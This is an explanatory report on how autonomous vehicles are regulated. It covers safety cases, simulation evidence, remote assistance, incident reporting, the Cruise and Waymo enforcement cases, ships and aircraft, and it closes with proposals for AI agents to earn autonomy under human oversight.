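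The manufacturer must also test the system in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads. Simulation can cover thousands of variations of the same encounter. Track tests recreate dangerous situations with real vehicles and dummy pedestrians, and road tests reveal situations the engineers didn't anticipate. Regulators audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. Sidley adds that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

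All of this goes into a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, which has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and meets the "competent and careful" standard. Fixed pass-or-fail tests play a smaller part. They are easy to check and treat every manufacturer alike, but engineers can tune a car to pass them. A car might brake perfectly for a dummy that steps out 20 metres ahead but respond badly when a child runs out at an angle. A safety case is more flexible, but two competent authorities can read the same one and disagree.

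The rules assume that the software will not learn on the road in ways that change its driving in real time. If it did, the system in traffic would soon differ from the one described in the safety case.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

A simulated crash costs nothing and hurts nobody, which is why developers run so many. But a simulation is evidence only if its results match what would happen on a real road. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, which EUR-Lex publishes, already set criteria for judging virtual tests. They divide the credibility of a simulation into five properties:

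- capability: what it can represent, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how closely its results match measurements
- correctness: whether its data and code are sound
- usability: whether the people who run it have the necessary training and experience
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the operating limits and the claim in question.

To check the simulation's accuracy, the shuttle's engineers could measure 60 real stops and reproduce each one in the simulation. Suppose the simulated distances are within 30 centimetres of the real ones on dry and wet tarmac, but on wet leaves the simulated shuttle stops in 9 metres and the real one takes 14. The company can then simulate as many encounters on tarmac as it likes, but it can't use the simulation for encounters on leaves. A June amendment to the Global Technical Regulation, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers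 to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, which here would include the error on wet leaves.

Engineers have to check each part of the simulation separately. A simulation with accurate brakes will still produce too few crashes if its pedestrians always look before they step out. Pedestrian behavior is much harder to check than braking, because engineers can't stage hundreds of real near misses to compare with the simulated ones. Simulation therefore provides stronger evidence for claims about the vehicle than for claims about how other people will react to it.

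### Monitoring and recording after approval

Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, cybersecurity incidents, emergency manoeuvres, unauthorised modifications and driving outside the operating limits among the reportable events. Many of these events hurt nobody but still test the safety case. If the shuttle makes one trip in fog, its third subclaim is false, and the authority can learn this from the report without waiting for an injury.

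The European Commission has studied whether less obvious warning signs, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, can also help. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, it tested these measures on an American data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance measure had an "area under the curve" of 0.883, which means it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is good enough to spot a worsening trend, but normal driving is so common that most individual alarms would be false. The data also come from human drivers, so the signs that precede crashes by driverless vehicles may be different.

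Each vehicle must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data. A May 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require it to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. At 25 kilometres an hour, the shuttle travels 49 metres in seven seconds, so investigators would see its approach to the hedge. They would need other logs to find out whether a sensor had begun to fail ten minutes earlier.

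Images also can't show why the system failed to brake. This is a particular problem for "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. In October 2026, Japan pointed out that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's decision or find the root cause of a crash. The working group has not yet decided whether these systems need their own requirements.

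### Who assesses the case and whom the rules bind

The two versions have nearly the same technical content but very different legal effects.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement, whose parties include the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea | 1998 agreement, whose parties include the United States, Canada and China |
| Who assesses the safety case | A government's type-approval authority, before sale | Whoever national law designates |
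| Legal force | Binding on countries that apply it | None until a country writes it into its own rules |
| Approval in one country | Valid in the others that apply it | No effect elsewhere |
| Start | About 30 January 2027, unless too many parties object | Established by the vote on 24 June 2026 |

Press accounts of the starting date differ. The rules were expected to take effect in roughly one month, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. An official of the UN working party told AFP that they would take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The UN's formal notice supports the later date for No. 185, since the six-month objection period runs from 30 July 2026 and the regulation enters into force on the day it counts as adopted. At least 13 of the agreement's 62 parties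 would have to object to block it, which is unlikely because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. An individual country can still opt out by giving notice in time.

The Global Technical Regulation is established without such a waiting period. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a vote by the forum formally establishes it. Each country is then expected to start incorporating all or part of it, or to tell the forum why it can't. Manufacturers have no new duties until their country incorporates it.

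In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Unless those countries write a stricter rule, a company there could launch a vehicle without outside approval of its safety case. The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving. In July 2026, NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on voluntary guidance that might include chapters on safety cases and safety management. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July, which applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

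Under the 1958 agreement, a country may have to accept a vehicle based on another country's assessment. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to the authority of a country that receives an approved vehicle. The British representative answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This makes sense, since only the granting authority examines the safety case. But pedestrians in the receiving country may then depend on the skill of foreign officials, and a manufacturer may be tempted to apply wherever it expects the least demanding review.

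### How Waymo decides to release new software

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, describes the company's process in unusual detail. It sorts hazards by source. Some come from the design of the hardware and software, as when a computer fails. Others come from driving behaviour, such as pulling out too close to a cyclist, or from running the service, as when a passenger leaves a door open. Waymo needs evidence about all of these hazards, and reviewers check whether the argument is coherent and whether each piece of evidence is credible.

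*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by many of the same people, explains how the company applies this to a new version of the software. In outline:

1. Engineers fix a release candidate, which is one version of the software for stated roads and conditions.
2. Teams compare it with criteria that cover, among other things, system faults, cybersecurity, traffic rules, the treatment of pedestrians and cyclists, and the crash rate that simulation predicts.
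3. Where the candidate falls short, specialists estimate the remaining risk and look for ways to reduce it, such as keeping the software off certain roads.
4. Managers responsible for safety decide whether to release it, and refer difficult cases to more senior people.
5. Staff monitor the cars after release, and use what they learn to revise the tests and criteria.

One criterion is how well the system avoids collisions that someone else starts. Waymo compares its system with a computer model of a human driver who is never impaired and never looks away from the danger. Scanlon and colleagues (2022) tested both in 16 simulated conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Arizona. The model driver avoided 10 of the collisions (62.5%) and Waymo's system avoided 12 (75%). The model is a demanding benchmark, because no real person pays attention all the time, but a difference of two cases is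 not strong evidence that the system is better than the model.

In its papers, Waymo explains what it measures but not the thresholds that a candidate has to meet. An outsider can therefore judge whether the process is sensible but not whether the standard is high. The process is also fallible. Waymo presumably used it to approve the software that drove past stopped school buses in Austin, even though obeying traffic rules is one of the criteria.

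Companies can also use UL 4600, a voluntary standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, the critic of net-harm statistics, was its main author. The standard requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for driving. It gives long lists of topics the case should cover, and a company must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. A prompt about road surfaces might well have led the shuttle's engineers to consider the wet leaves. An independent assessor must review the safety case, but may work for the same company.

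The standard also links the safety case to later monitoring through "safety performance indicators", which are measurements that show whether a claim in the case is still true. For the shuttle, the company could count how often the sensors first detect a pedestrian at the hedge from less than 10 metres away. If that happens once, the first subclaim needs work, even if the pedestrian was unharmed. Detecting the problem from crash totals would take years.

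### When authors look for proof of safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft. In it, the company rated fuel leaks as "improbable", meaning that they might affect one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet, although the fleet had averaged about 40 leaks a year.

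Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had submitted it with around 40% of the hazards still open, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved it anyway. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

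Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believes that the method itself encourages this. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she points to confirmation bias, people's tendency to notice and favour evidence for what they already believe. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather engineers try to show that it is unsafe, as they do in traditional hazard analysis.

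There are good arguments for keeping safety cases, though they don't answer Leveson's point about motive. Nimrod was one bad safety case, and Haddon-Cave wanted to reform the method rather than abolish it. He recommended calling the documents "risk cases", making them short and easy to understand, and closely involving the people who use the equipment in writing them. The obvious alternative is a detailed rulebook, but nobody yet knows what to put in one for a new kind of machine. The shuttle example shows why motive still matters, because the company ran 500 tests that were almost bound to succeed, while the assessor thought of the leaves because her task was to find a way for the shuttle to fail.

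### Assessors and what they can know

An assessor can challenge only what she knows about, and most of that comes from the developer. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, software called MCAS could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. Dominic Gates reported in *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (Seattle Times, 2019) that Boeing told the American aviation regulator in its safety analysis that the software could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, and many of the regulator's engineers didn't know. The software was involved in two crashes that killed 346 people.

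The supply chain could create a similar problem for cars. Britain has looked at letting authorities approve an automated driving system as a separate unit, which a supplier could then sell to several carmakers. This would avoid repeated assessments of the same system, but companies might withhold information and legal responsibility could be unclear, according to Britain's October 2026 paper on the idea.

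Some regulators may not have the expertise to use the information even when they get it. UN talks on replacing physical vehicle tests with virtual ones have not yet settled what qualifications authorities and their technical services need, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The rules also have gaps. In September 2026, Britain identified requirements in No. 185 with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. A good assessor will probably check the requirements that lack a provision anyway, but an inexperienced one may only follow the provisions. The FIA, the international motoring federation, rightly calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. A second working group has until January 2029 to draft improvements.

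The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI in vehicles through an additional management system, partly to avoid approving every updated model again. That would save a lot of work, but it would make authorities depend even more on a company's account of its own processes. The proposal seems unwise while so few people know how to audit such processes well.

### Remedies and whether they work

AAMVA (2026), the association of North American officials who license drivers and vehicles, proposed several remedies in its comments on the draft. It wants independent third parties to review each safety case, companies to publish summaries that leave out trade secrets, and safety cases to be updated as operating data arrive. It also suggests auditing the management system periodically instead of reviewing it only at the start, and creating an international database of incidents, which would make assessors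 less dependent on any one developer. For example, if three companies' cars had skidded on wet leaves, an assessor elsewhere would know to ask about that hazard. The UN working party has since set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios, which could serve some of the same purpose.

There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, Britain introduced a requirement in the 1990s, still in force, that offshore oil and gas installations have safety cases. It has had no offshore disaster on that scale since. But companies also changed their equipment and training in those years, so nobody can say how much the safety cases contributed.

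Leveson points to the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme. The navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. After the last, the Thresher, sank with 129 people on board, the navy began to certify that each submarine could keep water out and recover from flooding. Inspectors accept only verifiable facts, such as measurements and test results, and the people who judge safety don't answer to those responsible for cost and schedule. The only submarine the navy has lost since, the Scorpion in 1968, was not certified. This is encouraging evidence for independent checks of verifiable facts, although submarines improved in other ways too. It is weaker evidence for driverless cars, because inspectors can't test software on every street the way they can test a weld for leaks.

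Reviewing the argument does at least find errors. Greenwell and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, examined three safety arguments from industry and found faulty reasoning in all of them. Nobody knows how many errors such reviews miss, but an authority could find out by taking a sound safety case, removing the tests on wet leaves and two or three other necessary pieces of evidence, and counting how many of the gaps its assessors notice.

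## Operating limits, remaining human roles and withdrawal of permission

An authority that accepts a safety case agrees that nobody will approve the machine's individual decisions. A driverless taxi service still needs a lot of people to decide where the cars may run, respond to requests for help from stuck cars, collect cars that have stopped, and report what went wrong. Officials read those reports and can shrink the permitted area or close the service.

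### One driverless trip

Suppose a woman books a driverless taxi across a Californian city. The company's software first checks the trip against the operating limits. The whole route must lie inside the permitted area, the permit must allow driving in the current weather, and the car's sensors, brakes and computers must pass a self-test. The quickest route uses a freeway, which this car is not permitted to use, so the software plans a slower one.

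A driverless vehicle's operating limits can change during a trip. Under the rules in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can close an area to driverless vehicles by electronic message. The company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles out.

Halfway through the trip, a removal van blocks the street, and the software can't determine whether a man waving beside it wants the car to wait or go around. The car stops and sends a request, with its camera images, to a remote assistance centre. A worker there sees that the man is directing traffic onto the other side of the road and draws a path around the van. The software checks the path against its sensor data, waits for a cyclist to pass, and then drives the car along the path.

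A kilometre later, the car's distance sensor fails. The car is now outside its operating limits, so it performs its fallback. It slows down, looks for a space clear of junctions and fire hydrants, pulls in and turns on its hazard lights. If there were no such space, it would have to stop in its lane, where another driver might hit it or it might block an ambulance. The company sends a second car for the passenger and a technician for the first car.

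California's reporting rules cover system failures and immobilised vehicles as well as collisions, so the company reports the stop even though nobody was hurt. One failed sensor means little, but twenty in a month might mean that a supplier has changed a part.

Nobody was watching this taxi until it sent a remote worker a request for help. Remote assistance therefore does nothing about problems the software fails to recognise. If the software had misclassified the waving man as a tree, it would not have sent a request.

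### What remote workers can and cannot do

Remote assistance means giving information or advice to a car that keeps driving itself. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance. Most companies avoid remote driving, partly because of delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. A request and its answer therefore take about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds to travel, plus the time the worker needs to look at the images and respond. Remote workers can help a car that can wait, but they are too slow to prevent a collision.

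In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told him that Aurora's staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate its driverless trucks, and that a truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers its request. Waymo's reply described one exception, in which specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, though they had never done this outside training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report Markey's office wrote on the replies. California requires a permit for remote drivers but only a driver's licence for remote assistants, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying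 Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

In February, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Half of the assistants were in the Philippines. All seven companies refused to say how often their staff help, and the rate can't be calculated from the staffing figures. Waymo's cars were driving 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer up to 8,400 an hour, or one for every three miles driven. The actual number of requests might be close to that or a hundredth of it.

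Waymo answered that the raw count is a trade secret and a poor measure of how well the cars drive, since the software resolves most requests before anyone replies. The second point is a good reason to publish a better number, such as how often a reply from remote staff changes what the car does. An authority needs some such figure because the cars and the remote staff produce the safety record together, so the old record may no longer apply if the company doubles its fleet but not its staff.

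The average workload also doesn't show what happens when many cars request help at once. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The company later said that a spike in requests had created a backlog. If 700 cars send requests at once and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, 70 people need five minutes to clear the queue, and during a blackout the waiting cars could block fire engines.

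Less is known about how often remote workers make mistakes, but one error is well documented. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

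Every company had assured the senator that its software would ignore dangerous advice. The software can do this when the sensors contradict the advice, as when a suggested path runs through a cyclist. But the Austin car requested advice because it couldn't interpret the scene well enough itself, so it had little to check the advice against. A safer design would keep the car stationary whenever wrong advice could endanger a child, unless two people separately confirmed that it could go. This would cause some delay at each bus.

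The senator's office wondered whether the person who answered had an American driving licence, since Waymo's staff in the Philippines need only a local one. According to the NTSB, this worker was in Novi, Michigan, so moving all the jobs to the United States would not have prevented the error, though it might have other benefits. The cause could as easily have been poor images, a badly worded question or an ordinary lapse by a human supervisor.

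### Widening permission in stages

California gives permission in steps, and each step tests something that the previous one couldn't.

| Stage | What a company needs first | What the stage can show |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A testing permit | How often the driver has to take over |
| Testing with no driver | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver | Whether the fallback and remote assistance work with nobody at the wheel |
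| Deployment to the public | Another 50,000 test miles, without a driver | Rarer failures, as the mileage grows |
| Paying passengers | Approval from the California Public Utilities Commission | Problems with pick-ups, stranded riders and complaints |
| New areas | The DMV's approval of wider limits | Whether the old evidence holds on new streets |

The mileage figures date from April 2026 and are ten times higher for heavy trucks. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) confirms that a company must follow the sequence. The company also needs a safety case that covers hardware, software and operations.

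Driving 50,000 miles proves very little about a system's safety on its own. In the insurance institute's study of Waymo, human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles, or about 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A system ten times as dangerous would average two crashes over that distance, but would have no crashes 13% of the time. The mileage requirement can therefore exclude very dangerous systems, but officials have to judge the rest mainly from the safety case.

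Few companies advance from testing autonomous vehicles with a driver to deploying them without one. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, six that had received a permit to test without one, and three that had ever received permission to deploy without one.

Even a company with a long record has to get permission to operate in new places. Until 21 November 2025, Waymo could operate in Northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that the DMV then expanded Waymo's permitted areas in both Northern and Southern California, but Waymo still needed the utilities commission's approval to serve San Diego. Waymo began expanding there in August 2026. Nine months is a long wait if the cars are safer than human drivers, but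 it also gives a company time to map the streets and train the local fire service.

### Permission in Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets separate permissions for the vehicle and the people who run it. A minister authorises a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally, and an authorised self-driving entity is then responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle can travel without a user-in-charge (the person who has immunity for how the vehicle drives), a licensed operator must oversee its journeys and deal with breakdowns. Taxi and bus services can also apply for a passenger permit, and local licensing authorities must consent to services that resemble taxis.

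This division lets an authority act against the party responsible for a problem. If one operator leaves stopped cars in the road for an hour because it has too few staff, the authority can suspend that operator's licence while others continue to run the same model. If the model fails to detect cyclists, the authority can suspend the authorisation, which affects every operator using the model. The Act also provides for fines, notices that order a company to fix a problem, and inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame.

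In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover features such as brakes and lights but not automated driving. After that, the federal regulator, NHTSA, requires crash reports, investigates possible defects and can order a recall. A manufacturer needs NHTSA's permission in advance only if its design departs from the standards, as with Zoox's taxis, which have no steering wheel. States decide who may operate on their roads, so a company can need several permits in California and far fewer in a neighbouring state.

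Self-certification has had the clear advantage of producing data. Waymo built up much of its early driverless mileage in Arizona, where the rules were light, and that record is now the best evidence that any such system is safe. But self-certification leaves the first public test of a new system to the company's judgement, which is acceptable only if the company is careful and honest. Britain asks for more before a system is used in public. In 2025 the government aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to tell whether British officials will be any better at finding faults.

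### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was programmed to pull out of traffic. The car moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

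The car's fallback, pulling over, caused much of the harm. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day and played them a video. According to the DMV, the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. Officials learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars weren't safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

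Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full version, but a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing all of it clearly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting, and those who attended relied on the video to show it instead of mentioning it themselves. The firm blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. The DMV's finding was harsher, but an official who never heard about the dragging lacked the same information whether or not Cruise intended to deceive.

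Cruise's early crash reports to NHTSA also failed to mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. The company agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024, and in November it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

The DMV took Cruise's whole fleet off the road over one crash, which a human driver had started. This could have caused injuries if the cars were safer than human drivers on average, but the DMV could only know the average from what Cruise reported. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, and estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, officials would have needed years to discover the fault from crash totals, but a complete account of this crash was enough to reveal it.

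### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces this to the combination of two features that were each reasonable. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, and a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that release, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on.

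The main events of that year were:

- 22 September: Waymo's monitoring staff find the first known case.
- 17 October: NHTSA opens an investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives media reports as the reason.
- 30 October: a Waymo safety committee decides to release an urgent fix, outside the normal schedule.
- 5 to 17 November: Waymo installs the fix in all 3,067 affected cars.
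- 20 November: Austin's school district complains of five more violations since 5 November.
- 10 December: Waymo files the recall.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, and there were no collisions. The recall created a public record of the cause and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check, but it did not change the cars, which had all received the fix more than three weeks earlier.

The school district demanded that Waymo stop running from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until its cars would obey the law, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. An email in Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, shows that NHTSA asked on 24 November whether Waymo had stopped running during those hours. Waymo refused the district's demand and, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*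 (2025), considered its software fix sufficient. The district had no power to force Waymo to stop, and Texas law also prevents cities from making their own rules for driverless cars.

Waymo had a reason to keep operating, since some of its passengers would otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who illegally pass the district's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year. That total isn't a fair comparison by itself, because there are far more human drivers. But Waymo could have kept its cars off streets with bus stops when school buses were running, without suspending the whole service. This would have protected the children, though some rides would have taken longer.

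The violations continued. Some of the five in November may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix, but that can't explain the later ones. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests, and two or three more violations followed. A test this short is weak evidence, since even 30 correct stops in a row would show only that the cars probably failed less than one time in ten. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, including the one in which the remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

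In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true, because the fix may have removed the original fault but left others. The January car did stop, and failed for a different reason. If so, Waymo fixed one cause of the behaviour and treated that as proof that the behaviour would not recur.

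### What withdrawal requires

In a third case, an authority narrowed permission instead of ending it. In spring 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. The company paused freeway rides in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026), and returned to freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

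California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the ban will last until the company shows that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too. Its taxis still run on ordinary streets, where most of the evidence for their safety comes from.

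| | Cruise | School buses | Freeways |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the problem came to light | A crash, then another agency | Company monitoring, media reports and bus cameras | Repeated incidents on the road |
| Who could restrict the service | California's DMV | Nobody in Austin who asked for it | California's DMV |
| What happened | Both driverless permits suspended | Software fix and recall, with no pause | Ban from freeways only |
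| Time taken | 22 days from the crash | 56 days from the first known case to the last fix | 6 days from the first November incident |

Timely data matters most, because officials can't act on events they don't know about. The bus violations were discovered partly because the district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses. Company reports can also alert officials. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), a mandatory crash report prompted the agency to open an investigation on 28 January 2026 into a Waymo car that had struck a child near a school.

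An authority also needs a trigger, a result that it has said in advance will lead to action. Without one, the company can explain away each incident separately. Suppose officials expect one illegal pass of a bus a month in a city and decide to restrict the service if there are four or more in a month. Chance alone would produce that many in about 2% of months, or roughly one false alarm every four years. If a bad update raised the average to six a month, officials would have an 85% chance of noticing within the first month. Triggers like this suit frequent, minor violations, but in a case like Cruise's, a single event has to be enough to lead to action.

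Regulators need the power to restrict part of a service as well as suspend all of it. An official who can only suspend the whole service will hesitate over a fault that affects only school mornings, and may well do nothing. California's 2026 rules make it easier to act early because they let the DMV limit fleet size, location, speed and the weather in which vehicles operate. The DMV can also revoke a permit for an "unreasonable risk", but Covington notes that the regulations don't define the term, so a company could dispute whether its record meets that test.

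Finally, people must be able to manage without the service. Stopping a driverless taxi service is fairly harmless if other taxis and buses are available and the cars finish their trips instead of halting in the road. It becomes harder if the service grows so large that competitors close and hospital staff depend on it to reach night shifts. Officials might then tolerate a fault they would have acted on when the fleet was small. The problem is worse for a power-grid controller, because switching it off could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. Such a system needs a tested replacement before anyone can safely withdraw permission.

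### Ships and aircraft

A car's fallback is simple because a stationary car at the roadside is fairly safe. Ships have no fallback this simple, because a large vessel can take more than a mile to stop and drifts without power. In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore, with a full crew and a pilot who knew the harbour on board. It hit a bridge, which collapsed and killed six people.

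The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, is writing a code for autonomous ships in two steps. It planned to adopt a voluntary version for cargo ships in May 2026, and a binding version is due to take effect in January 2032. In between, the IMO wants to learn from ships that use the voluntary code. Like an autonomous car, a ship has a defined set of operating conditions and planned fallback states for when it leaves them. But every ship must have a human master, who may be ashore and must be able to intervene when necessary. This is stricter than the rule for driverless taxis, which nobody has to watch. Human intervention is also more practical at sea, because a ship's officer often has minutes to avoid a collision. If the satellite link failed in mid-ocean, a master ashore would have difficulty intervening, so the ship would still need a fallback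 that works without the master.

EASA has not got that far with its level 3, at which a system decides and acts by itself. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, and in its first AI roadmap, in 2020, the agency did not expect autonomous commercial flights before about 2035. A small drone may be able to hover for a few minutes or come down by parachute, but an airliner can't stop in flight and is safe only once it is on a runway, which may be three hours away when it is over an ocean.

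The longer a vehicle takes to reach safety, the more reliable its fallback equipment has to be. Suppose an authority accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance that the equipment will fail while it is in use. A car needs it for about ten seconds, so one failure in every 28 hours of use would be acceptable (10,000 × 10 seconds). An airliner that needs it for three hours would require equipment that fails only once in 30,000 hours. That equipment also has to land the aircraft, which is among the hardest parts of the flight.

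Some light aircraft can already land themselves if the pilot can't fly. Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators first approved in 2020, can choose an airport, warn air traffic control, land and stop the engine. In December 2025 it landed a twin-engined aircraft near Denver after the cabin lost pressure, in what Garmin described as its first use in a real emergency. This is encouraging, but one landing by a system that backs up a pilot is very little evidence about a system that would replace one.

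If an aviation authority grounds a type of aircraft, those already in the air are in much the same position as a survey vehicle deep underwater. Unless they have a separate landing system, they would have to land using the software that led to the order.

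## Whether AI agents can earn autonomy in the same way

Waymo needed years to drive 271 million miles, but an AI agent can build a record much faster, because a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. Researchers and companies have therefore proposed that agents start under close supervision and gain autonomy as their record improves. This could work for some agents, but a driverless taxi's record is good evidence only because of certain facts about driving that don't hold for much of what agents do.

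### Proposals for earned autonomy

In May 2026, AI developers, academics and government safety institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and drew up ten principles for managing agents. According to the principle on human oversight, nobody can approve every action in a long task, so people should make decisions at set points, depending on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. If data on an agent's performance show that it is reliable, the developer can relax the approval requirements. The principle gives no figure for how reliable the agent must be, or over how many actions.

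Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, compare this progression to that of automated driving. In their scheme, an agent first only gives advice, then plans and acts together with people, then does narrow tasks alone under human review, and finally acts more freely within limits that people can audit. They want an agent to move up a stage when it has demonstrated its reliability. They illustrate the scheme with an agent that answers customers' emails, but they haven't tested this example.

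Another proposal is for an outside body to certify how autonomous an agent may be. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. To get an "autonomy certificate", the developer submits the agent with evidence that it will operate at a stated level and no higher, and the certifying body runs its own tests. The certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and setting, so the developer has to renew it if any of these changes.

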